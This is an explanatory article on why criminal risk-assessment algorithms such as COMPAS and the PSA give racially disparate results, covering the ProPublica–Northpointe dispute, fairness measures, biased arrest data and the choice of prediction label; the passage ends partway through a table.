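# Why criminal risk-assessment algorithms produce racially disparate outcomes: the competing explanations

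## What risk-assessment tools do, and the dispute over COMPAS

A criminal risk-assessment tool is a formula or trained model that scores how likely a person is to have a new arrest or conviction, or to miss a court date. Courts, prisons and parole boards, mainly in the United States, use the scores when they decide whom to release and under what conditions. Black defendants tend to get higher scores than white defendants, and more often get a high score and then have no new arrest. The disparity became a national controversy after *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica, reported that a commercial tool named COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe (now equivant), which sold COMPAS, analyzed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. The two sides largely agree on the counts but disagree about how to interpret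 them, and researchers still disagree about what causes the disparity.

### From a criminal record to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest tool to follow, because its formula is public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 US jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which trains courts to use the tool. Court staff look up nine facts about a person just jailed on a new charge: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, any earlier misdemeanor, felony or violent conviction, any hearings missed in the past two years, any missed before that, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff take these facts from official records and ignore juvenile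 history and anything the person says in an interview.

Each fact adds points, and the number of points depends on the outcome being predicted. APPR's *How the PSA Works* describes separate results for a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. For example, a 22-year-old might have another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing in the past year. Under the *PSA Scoring Grids* from NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, this person gets 2 points towards the new-arrest total for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. The total is 7, and the maximum is 13 according to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). A fixed table then converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. A year later, at 23, the same person with the same record would have 5 points. The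 pending charge adds the most points in this example, and three times as many as a felony conviction would, although no court has ruled on it.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the PSA's designers appear to have set its points by fitting a logistic regression and rounding the results to whole numbers. (A logistic regression estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome by adding up weighted inputs.) Most tools in use are of this older, simpler kind. The only working example of more advanced machine learning they could identify is the Pennsylvania parole board's model, which averages many decision trees.

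COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, uses much more information than the PSA. ProPublica counted 137 questions, which staff answer from criminal records or put to the defendant. They include whether a parent ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take drugs. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, lists the categories as criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation. Northpointe has kept the exact formula secret, though attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. Race is not an input to COMPAS or the PSA, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the same of risk-assessment tools in general. The racial disparity therefore arises through other inputs, or through the outcomes researchers use to check the scores.

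A score becomes a label such as "high risk" only once someone picks a threshold. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A lower threshold flags more of the people who will be arrested again, but also more of those who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard the choice of threshold as normative. If the model is good, a 35 percent chance of a new arrest is a fact about the data, but whether 35 percent is "high" depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a crime.

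### Where the tools are in use, and how accurate they are

Bail is the most common setting for these tools in the United States. According to APPR, as of November 2026 courts use the PSA across Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, and in many counties elsewhere, for hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. Judges still make the final decision. Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, based on research from around 2019 and 2020, found that more than 60 percent of Americans lived somewhere that used a pretrial tool, but only 11 counties used COMPAS. COMPAS is famous less for its pretrial use than because ProPublica published the Broward County data, which hundreds of researchers could then download.

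Risk scores also inform decisions at sentencing and in prison. Angwin and colleagues listed nine states, including Virginia and Wisconsin, where judges received scores at sentencing in 2016. Federal prisons use a tool named PATTERN, which the US Government Accountability Office examined in *Federal Prisons* (January 2026). PATTERN combines static factors, which a prisoner cannot change, with dynamic ones, which a prisoner can. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the prison system to have such a tool and, as the National Institute of Justice notes, requires the Justice Department to revalidate it every year.

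The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well the scores predict reoffending. If 5 percent of people reoffend, a tool that never flags anyone is right 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore mostly report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC compares rankings, it does not depend on any threshold.

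Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Another review, of nine tools used at sentencing, found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range narrows to between 0.57 and 0.75, so the extremes are probably due partly to small samples. In the studies that APPR's *PSA Research* summarises, the PSA's new-arrest score had an AUC of 0.65 in Fulton County, Georgia, near the bottom of the pretrial range, and 0.61 in Pierce County, Washington, below it. These AUCs indicate moderate accuracy. When comparing a person who is rearrested with one who isn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the two in the wrong order roughly three times in ten, so any threshold will misclassify many people.

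### Four measures on one table

Suppose a court releases 100 defendants, and 40 of them have a new arrest within two years.

| | No new arrest | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 48 | 16 |
| High risk | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool classed as high-risk. Here that is 12 of 60, or 20 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool classed as low-risk, which is 16 of 40, or 40 percent. Two groups have equal error rates when they have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

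The rows give different measures. Of the 36 people in the high-risk class, 24, or two thirds, had a new arrest. Predictive parity holds when that share is the same in each group. Calibration requires the groups to match at every score, so in a second group, two thirds of high scorers and one quarter of low scorers (16 of 64 here) would need to have a new arrest. The groups may still differ in their base rate, the share of everyone in the group who has the outcome, which is 40 percent here. Researchers nearly always calculate the base rate from arrests, and this measured base rate may not match actual offending.

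The same 12 people appear in two fractions, 12 out of 60 and 12 out of 36. The first is the risk that a defendant who will not offend is wrongly flagged, so such a defendant has reason to care about it. The second is the chance that a high score is wrong, which is more useful to a judge who sees the score but does not know whether the defendant will offend. Most of the argument over COMPAS is between people who focus on the first fraction and people who focus on the second.

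### What ProPublica found in Broward County

*Machine Bias* opened with two arrests for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanors had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8, but she had no new charges in the next two years. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery had shoplifted tools. He received a 3 and later burgled a warehouse. The cases illustrate a false positive and a false negative, but they cannot isolate the effect of race, because the two people were also 23 years apart in age, and age was the strongest predictor of a higher score in ProPublica's own analysis.

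ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the statistical evidence. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court records running to April 1, 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. The reporters defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing court. To calculate error rates, they used 7,214 people for whom they believed they had enough follow-up, and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest.

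Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45 percent. The rate for white defendants was 23 percent (349 of 1,488). False negatives were more common among white defendants. Of the 966 white defendants who had a new arrest, 461 (48 percent) had a low score, compared with 532 of 1,901 Black defendants (28 percent). On the company's separate score for violent crime, the false positive rate was 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants.

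ProPublica also tested whether other differences between the groups explained Black defendants' higher scores. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later rearrested, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This result is less reliable than the error rates because it depends on how the regression handles age, which later researchers have disputed.

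### The replies

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* argued that ProPublica's error rates ignored the different base rates of Black and white defendants, and that with the right statistics COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own counts support much of this. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. On this view, unequal false positive rates are to be expected when an unbiased score is applied to two groups with different distributions of risk.

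ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of flagged defendants in each group had a new arrest, but denied that this settled the matter. Its reporters quoted Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who thought that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. The two fractions are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's reply did so when it said that COMPAS misclassified 45 percent of "black, higher risk defendants." In fact, 45 percent is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who received a higher score. Among Black defendants with a higher score, 37 percent had no new arrest, a smaller share than among white defendants with a higher score.

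Two criminologists and a federal courts official, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, independently defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016). They reanalysed 5,278 of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's files. They used a standard from educational and psychological testing, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. COMPAS did well by that standard. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Rearrest rates rose with the risk class in both groups and were fairly close within each class: 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants in the low class, 56 and 53 percent in the medium class, and 75 and 73 percent in the high class. Once the regression included the COMPAS score, adding race did not significantly improve the prediction.

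Flores and colleagues also had several objections to ProPublica's method. They wrote that Northpointe had designed the recidivism score for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That may well be right, but it is more a criticism of Broward County than of ProPublica, because the county was using these scores to decide on release before trial. They also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. Yet when they counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, their table showed false positive rates of 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. Both rates fell sharply, but the ratio between them grew from about two to about three. ProPublica had made the same point to Northpointe.

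At the original threshold, Flores and colleagues got false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28 and 50 percent, almost what ProPublica had reported. Nobody in the exchange showed that the error rates were equal, or that defendants with the same score reoffended at very different rates depending on race. Researchers soon proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot in general have both equal error rates and scores that predict the same likelihood of reoffending for each group.

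The exchange left open why the base rates differed. Flores and colleagues wrote at one point that the gap in rearrest rates describes "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", and at another that the gap in scores reflects true differences in the likelihood of recidivism. Their data can support the first claim but cannot establish the second, because they contain arrests and no independent measure of offending.

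### An error in the data

Both sides also missed a mistake in ProPublica's data. The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody the county scored after April 1, 2014 could have had two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept these people in its file only if they had a new arrest. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed this by plotting defendants by assessment date. All 998 people in the file who were assessed after the 2014 cutoff were recidivists. Without them, the two-year recidivism rate falls from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent.

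The table gives the percentages for each version of the data, with Black defendants first and white defendants second.

| | ProPublica | Flores and colleagues | Barenstein (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 51 / 39 | 52 / 39 | 43 / 30 |
| False positive rate | 45 / 23 | 42 / 22 | 45 / 23 |
| False negative rate | 28 / 48 | 28 / 50 | 28 / 49 |
| Had a new arrest, among those flagged | 63 / 59 | 65 / 59 | 55 / 49 |

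ProPublica's central finding holds despite the error. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, whom the error did not affect. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 extra recidivists had much the same scores as the other recidivists.

Barenstein's counts weaken some of the other arguments on both sides. On these counts, COMPAS flags were less reliable than either side thought, and flags for white defendants were wrong slightly more often than right. The gap in reliability between Black and white defendants, which Northpointe wanted to be zero, grows from about four percentage points to six. ProPublica's reporters had argued that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk, since it flagged 35 percent of them while 39 percent had a new arrest. On Barenstein's counts, it flagged 32 percent and 30 percent had a new arrest,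 so the underestimate disappears. For Black defendants, the figures are 57 and 43 percent, which strengthens ProPublica's complaint that COMPAS flagged too many of them.

The same pattern of errors appears with other tools and outside Florida. A 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, which ProPublica cites as a model for its own method, tested a tool called the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. The tool wrongly classed 43 percent of the Black men and 28 percent of the white men as high risk. The PSA uses no questionnaire, yet its false positives in Lucas County, Ohio, were more common among Black people than among others, according to a 2021 study that APPR summarises. A secret formula or intrusive questions about family and friends therefore cannot fully explain the disparity.

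### The competing diagnoses

The main explanations for the disparity differ over which part of the process, from arrest to courtroom, causes it. Police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, which would distort both the criminal histories used to calculate a score and the new arrests researchers use to check it. Designers may have chosen the wrong label (the recorded outcome a model learns to predict), for instance by counting an arrest for driving on an expired licence alongside an arrest for robbery. The inputs may carry different information about Black and white defendants, while the outcomes are missing for everyone a judge kept in jail. Black and white defendants may reoffend at different rates, whatever the social causes, in which case even an accurate tool would give them different scores on average. The unequal error rates may be the unavoidable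 mathematical result of applying a calibrated but imperfect score to groups with different base rates. Or much of the harm may arise in the courtroom, where judges decide how much weight to give a score and when to override the tool's recommendation.

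## Biased arrest records as training data

If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a model trained on those arrests will exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose, however well it predicts arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) give a strong version of this explanation in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, arguing that COMPAS is "not biased as a measure of rearrest" but is biased as a measure of reoffending. The evidence supports their view well for drug offences but poorly for violent ones.

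### From an offence to a record

Most offences never appear in anyone's criminal record. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes the path from offence to conviction as a funnel. The police must first learn of the offence. A victim or witness may report an assault or a burglary, but drug possession and drink-driving often have no victim to call, so police find these offences mainly through patrols and stops. The officer can then make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or give an informal warning, which usually leaves no record. An arrest may lead to a charge and then a conviction.

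Race can affect every step, either adding offences by Black people to the record or keeping them out. Heavier patrols in Black neighbourhoods will find more drug offences there. An officer may warn a white driver and cite a Black one. But people who distrust the police may not call them or give evidence, and detectives may put less effort into a case when the victim is Black. Both keep offences by Black people out of the record, because most violent crime is between people of the same race.

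Any resulting distortion affects the tool twice. If two men smoke cannabis equally often, but one does so on a heavily patrolled street, that man is more likely to have an old possession arrest, which raises his score, and a new one within two years, which counts as reoffending. A model trained on many such men will correctly learn that earlier arrests predict later ones, but part of that pattern reflects where police patrol.

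Criminal history has a large effect on scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of a risk tool used in federal probation, in which criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the difference between the average scores of Black and white people. The researchers took this as a sign that the tool was probably unbiased, since they did not regard criminal history as a proxy for race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that criminal history depends partly on whom the police arrest. The figure is compatible with both interpretations.

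### Why a check against arrests can miss the bias

Researchers usually test a tool by comparing its scores with later arrests, so the same distortion affects the test. Suppose that 40 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in the first group and half in the second. The measured reoffending rates are then 30 and 20 percent, and a tool that predicts arrests well will give the first group higher scores on average. The tool can also pass a calibration test, because among people with a predicted risk of 30 percent, 30 percent in each group are arrested again. But if those arrest rates hold at every score, 40 percent of these people in the first group and 60 percent in the second reoffend. Researchers who have only arrest data cannot detect this difference.

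In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how much hidden reoffending it would take to overturn the findings about COMPAS. For simplicity, they treated arrests as a complete record of reoffending by Black defendants and supposed that some white defendants had reoffended without an arrest. If 12 percent of white defendants had done so, the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate. The gap in error rates would remain even then, although Northpointe had blamed it on unequal base rates. Applying the paper's formulas to ProPublica's counts gives an actual false positive rate of 5 to 29 percent for white defendants, depending on how many of the hidden reoffenders had high scores, compared with 45 percent for Black defendants. The false negative rate would be at least 37 percent for white defendants, compared with 28 percent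 for Black defendants.

Northpointe's own evidence is more fragile. In the same scenario, the share of flagged white defendants who actually reoffended could be anywhere from 59 to 94 percent, while the share for Black defendants stays at 63 percent, so the rough predictive parity that Northpointe relied on could disappear. Because the 12 percent is an assumption, the exercise cannot prove that COMPAS predicts offending unfairly, but it weakens the argument that COMPAS is fair because its predictions agree well with arrests.

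Zilka and colleagues tried to measure the effect on risk scores. They randomly sampled 10,000 people from the criminal records of Harris County, Texas, and calculated four scores for each: the PSA's new-arrest and new-violent-arrest scores, a Virginia pretrial score and a British reconviction score. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest histories. Black people scored slightly higher, by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range.

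Zilka and colleagues then estimated how many offences had not led to an arrest. If surveys suggest that one offence in ten leads to an arrest, each arrest stands for ten offences, nine of them unseen. They did this separately by race, sex, age and type of crime, and assigned the unseen offences at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests. When they matched people on this partly simulated history, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 10.7 percent. On the PSA's new-arrest score, it rose from 1.1 to 7.1 percent, or about a third of a point on the six-point scale.

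The increase varied little when the researchers changed the simulation's main assumptions, but it depends on the arrest rates they used, which were national estimates applied to a single county. The study therefore estimates the difference in scores that would result from a difference in arrest rates, and is not separate evidence that arrest rates differ.

Using arrest data alone, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai find that Black people in the COMPAS data are rearrested at a rate 12 to 19 percentage points higher than otherwise similar white people. They regard this as a strong indication, though not conclusive proof, of racial bias in arrests. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the comparison accounts only for characteristics included in the data, and a real difference in reoffending would produce the same gap. Distinguishing biased arrests from a real difference requires a measure of offending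 that does not come from the police, such as people's own reports of their drug use or victims' descriptions of their attackers.

### Drug and traffic offences

Marijuana is a good test because a national health survey asks people how often they use it. In *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) divided the number of marijuana incidents in police files by the estimated number of days on which local people used the drug. They calculated this enforcement rate separately for Black and white people in about 2,080 counties, using data for 2017 to 2019 and adjusting for age, sex and poverty. In about 70 percent of the counties, the rate was more than twice as high for Black people. Some county estimates are noisy, but in 1,118 counties even the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two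 groups was above two. Counting only incidents that ended in an arrest made little difference.

Days of use may be the wrong measure, though, because some habits attract more police attention than others. Among men aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, Black users bought marijuana on 10 days a month and white users on 7. Thirty-five percent of the Black users and 20 percent of the white users made their latest purchase in public. When Butcher and colleagues used days of buying in public instead, the number of counties with a ratio above two fell from 1,494 to 574. By this measure, enforcement was noticeably heavier against white people in 372 counties. Exposure to the police therefore explains part of the disparity, perhaps a large part.

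Drug arrests can bias a risk-assessment tool even when officers have no racial motive. If officers arrest whoever is smoking on the street, the arrests will still exaggerate the difference in drug use between Black and white people, and so will a model trained on them. Butcher and colleagues describe an earlier dispute over drug arrests in Seattle, in which one group of researchers found that race-neutral factors could not explain the racial disparity and another attributed it to police deployment in high-crime areas. Under either explanation, drug arrests are a poor measure of who uses drugs.

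Traffic enforcement allows a cleaner comparison because phones record speed. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), Aggarwal and colleagues followed 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida using more than 19 million location readings. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding citation. The researchers detected no difference in how the groups drove, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025).

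This is probably the best evidence that officers treat the same conduct differently, but it bears only indirectly on risk scores. It concerns citations rather than arrests, and it groups all minority drivers together. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets as recidivism, but a stop can lead to an arrest if the officer finds drugs or an outstanding warrant. For arrests, Zilka and colleagues report that among men who admitted in a national survey to driving under the influence, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested for it.

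### Feedback between policing and data

Police departments also use crime records to decide where to patrol, so a bias in the records can reinforce itself. In an early demonstration, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared 2010 drug-crime records from the police department in Oakland, California, with a map of likely drug users, built by applying national survey answers to a simulated population of the city. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

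Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. For each day of 2011, the algorithm picked "hotspots" for extra patrols. These patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that the extra patrols would find 20 percent more crime wherever they went, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

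The study was a simulation, and The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, pointed out that it did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Other objections were that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum had answered similar objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, a human rights research group. The study used drug crime because surveys offer an independent measure of drug use, and most drug use takes place indoors, often at home. The feedback result also does not depend on the map of drug users. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders later studied the software in Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hotspots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but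 the analysts may themselves have been sending patrols to the wrong places.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as an urn in which each ball stands for a past crime in area A or area B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the area it stands for, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball for that area. If a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B, all patrols go to B in the long run. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the patrols settle into a split that depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, and the police never learn that the rates are equal.

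Crimes that residents report weaken this loop because they enter the data regardless of where police patrol. In the example above, if reports have the same weight as patrol discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area A about 46 percent of the patrols, close to the 48 percent justified by its share of crime. If reports have only a tenth of the total weight, A gets 38 percent. Feedback is therefore a serious concern for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, and a much smaller one for burglary or robbery. Where feedback occurs, people in the targeted areas build up longer records, which later raise their risk scores.

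### Violent offences

Victims of assault and robbery usually see the offender and can describe that person to someone other than the police. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of US households about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck 2021), a brief from the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, compares the offenders described in the survey with the people police arrested that year. If police arrested Black people more readily for the same violence, the Black share of arrests should be larger than the Black share of offenders. The table gives each group's share in percent. Serious crimes are rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault.

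| | Offenders, all incidents | Offenders, incidents reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfatal violent crime: Black | 29 | 35 | 33 |
| All nonfatal violent crime: white | 52 | 48 | 46 |
| All nonfatal violent crime: Hispanic | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Serious crimes only: Black | 36 | 43 | 36 |
| Serious crimes only: white | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| Serious crimes only: Hispanic | 16 | 12 | 21 |

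Black people made up 13 percent of the population and 33 percent of those arrested for violent crime, but also 29 percent of the violent offenders whom victims described. The difference between their shares of arrests and offenders is not statistically significant, and among incidents reported to the police, their share of arrests is the smaller of the two. For serious violence, the two shares are equal. White people make up a significantly smaller share of arrests than of offenders across all violent crime, but the difference is not significant among reported incidents. Hispanic people seem to be over-represented in arrests, although victims may not always have recognised an attacker as Hispanic.

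The survey relies on victims' perceptions, which were missing for race or ethnicity in 14 percent of incidents, and it cannot cover murder. Despite these weaknesses, it is evidence that Black people committed violent crimes at a significantly higher rate in 2018, whatever the social causes. That is hard to reconcile with Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's statement that they know of no evidence that Black people commit significantly more crime.

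Each racial group's share of arrests could match its share of offences nationally even if police in different places err in opposite directions. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues therefore examined individual incidents in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). They collected records of about 3.5 million violent offences known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each offence had one victim and one offender, and each of them was either Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of the cases with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for robbery and assault, and narrow for rape and murder.

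These figures leave out crimes that the police never heard about. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023; published in a statistics journal in 2024) corrects for this by using the victim survey to estimate how likely each kind of incident was to reach the police, then giving more weight to recorded incidents of kinds that often go unreported. It estimates that police learn of 48 percent of violent offences by Black offenders and 44 percent of those by white offenders, a difference that is not statistically significant. The table shows the percentage of offences that led to an arrest in each study, with Black offenders first and white offenders second.

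| | Offences known to police (2021 study) | All offences, estimated (2023 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 43 / 57 | 18 / 22 |
| Aggravated assault | 44 / 62 | 25 / 34 |
| Robbery | 19 / 36 | 9 / 17 |
| Rape (2023 study: all sex offences) | 25 / 27 | 5 / 5 |
| Murder | 67 / 73 | not covered |

On these figures, a violent offence by a Black person is less likely than one by a white person to lead to an arrest, or about equally likely. The diagnosis predicts that it would be more likely. Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, they made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But about half of Tennessee's recorded simple assaults by Black offenders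 were in Memphis, compared with 5 percent of those by white offenders, which lowers the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

Both teams also ran regressions to compare incidents that were similar in details such as injuries, weapons and the relationship between victim and offender. In the 2021 study, white offenders still had slightly higher odds of arrest for assault and clearly higher odds for robbery. After the correction for unreported crime, only the robbery difference remained, and white offenders' odds of arrest were about 23 percent higher.

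Neither result deserves much weight as an estimate of the effect of race. When Fogliato and colleagues refitted their 2021 model to different subsets of the data, the coefficient for the offender's race changed size and sometimes sign. White offenders generally had higher odds of arrest than Black offenders when the victim was white, but lower odds for simple assault and rape when the victim was Black. The 2023 study found a different pattern for assault, in which Black offenders had an advantage mainly when the victim was Black. A single number for the effect of race on arrest is therefore misleading, and Fogliato and colleagues warned against drawing causal conclusions from such a model.

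### Neglect of Black victims

At least four fifths of the assaults in the 2021 study involved two people of the same race, so when police fail to solve an assault by a Black offender, the victim is usually Black too. It would therefore be a mistake to read the low arrest rates as leniency towards Black offenders. Criminologists' "benign neglect" hypothesis is that police put less effort into crimes against Black victims in segregated or poor areas. Two findings fit this hypothesis. Arrest rates in the study were highest when both people were white and lowest when both were Black, and the racial gap was small for murder, a crime that police have little freedom to ignore.

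Other findings fit this explanation less well. Police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders had about as many officers per incident as other agencies, so a simple shortage of staff does not explain their lower arrest rates. In the 2021 regressions, police were slightly more likely to make an arrest for assault when the victim was white, but in the 2023 study this difference was no longer statistically significant. Fogliato and colleagues' second explanation is that heavy-handed policing has left many Black residents unwilling to help with investigations. They could not test it properly because the police files contain little information about cooperation. Police could also be both neglecting these victims and alienating the witnesses.

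If either explanation is right, Black neighbourhoods get too much policing for drugs and too little protection from violence. The two errors do not cancel out in the data, because they affect different people. A man with two arrests for possession looks riskier than he is, while a man who has committed several unsolved assaults looks safer than he is. A tool trained on violent rearrests would tend to underestimate risk in a city like Memphis, where most offenders are Black.

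Whether arrest records for property crime are biased is largely untested. Victims of burglary and theft often never see the offender, so surveys cannot provide the comparison with arrests that they provide for violence. This makes any overall estimate of the bias in arrest records uncertain. Minor offences make up most arrests, and Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova see most reason to suspect unequal enforcement for these offences. A score that predicts any new arrest is therefore more exposed to this bias than one that predicts only violent arrests. Zilka and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation, with a Black–white gap of 7.1 percent on the PSA's new-arrest score and 4.7 percent on its violent-arrest score.

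Some researchers therefore prefer to test tools against violent arrests only. The results for COMPAS suggest that biased arrests are not the whole explanation. If they were the main cause of the unequal false positive rates, the disparity should be much smaller for violent crime, where there is little sign that police over-arrest Black people. But ProPublica found that the false positive rate of the COMPAS violence score was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, similar to the disparity for recidivism in general. The comparison is imperfect because, even when the outcome is limited to violent arrests, unequal policing can still affect the score through a criminal history that includes drug arrests.

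## The choice of what to predict

A risk score can mislead even when every arrest record is accurate, because the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant mainly wants to know whether that person will hurt someone or disappear before trial. A tool trained on arrests for any offence predicts a broader outcome that counts shoplifting as much as assault, and shoplifting is far more common. Under this explanation, the racial disparity comes from the designer's choice of what to predict rather than from errors in the records.

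The choice of what to predict can produce racial disparities even when arrest records are unbiased. Suppose two racial groups commit violent offences at the same rate, but one is poorer and commits more petty theft, and the police catch every offender. A tool trained to predict any new arrest will correctly predict more arrests in the poorer group and give its members higher scores. A judge who reads those scores as a measure of danger will detain too many of them. Training the model on violent arrests would help, but fairer policing would not, because the policing in this example is already fair. In real data, biased records and a poorly chosen prediction target often occur together, since unequal enforcement is most likely for minor offences.

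### What each label measures

The table compares five possible labels. The last column gives their likely effects, based on how each outcome arises. For technical violations and missed court dates, these are expectations, not measured racial differences.

| Label | What it records | Who may look riskier than they are |
|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | Police suspicion of any offence, usually a minor one | People in heavily policed areas, and people who commit only petty offences |
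| New violent arrest | Police suspicion of a violent offence | People in places where police solve more of the violent crime |
| Reconviction | A guilty plea or verdict | People who plead guilty to get out of jail sooner |
| Technical violation | A breach of supervision rules, such as a failed drug test | People whom probation officers watch closely |
| Missed court date | Absence from a hearing, for whatever reason | People without transport, childcare or a steady address |

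These categories are less clear-cut in practice. PATTERN, the federal prison tool, has a general score and a violent score. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the general label counts any new arrest within three years of release, including for drink-driving but not for other traffic offences, and any return to federal custody, which can follow a technical violation. The violent label covers homicide, sexual assault, robbery and assault, but also weapons offences, so a person can apparently count as a violent recidivist without having attacked anyone.

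Counting reconvictions instead of rearrests excludes arrests that prosecutors drop for lack of evidence, but also real offences whose witnesses would not testify. The outcome then depends on the decisions of prosecutors and judges as well as the police. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced that it would work with a data science programme at the University of California, Berkeley, to assemble reconviction data for released prisoners. The National Institute of Justice thought a reconviction label might reduce some of PATTERN's racial differences, but in 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready.

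A missed court date is the clearest example of how an accurate record can be a poor measure. The court knows for certain who was absent, but the same label covers a defendant who fled the state and one who forgot the date and would have come if reminded by text message.

The choice of label can change which group appears riskier. The next table gives the percentage of people released from federal prison in the year ending September 2019 who had each outcome within three years.

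| | Any new arrest or return to custody | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 43 | 13 |
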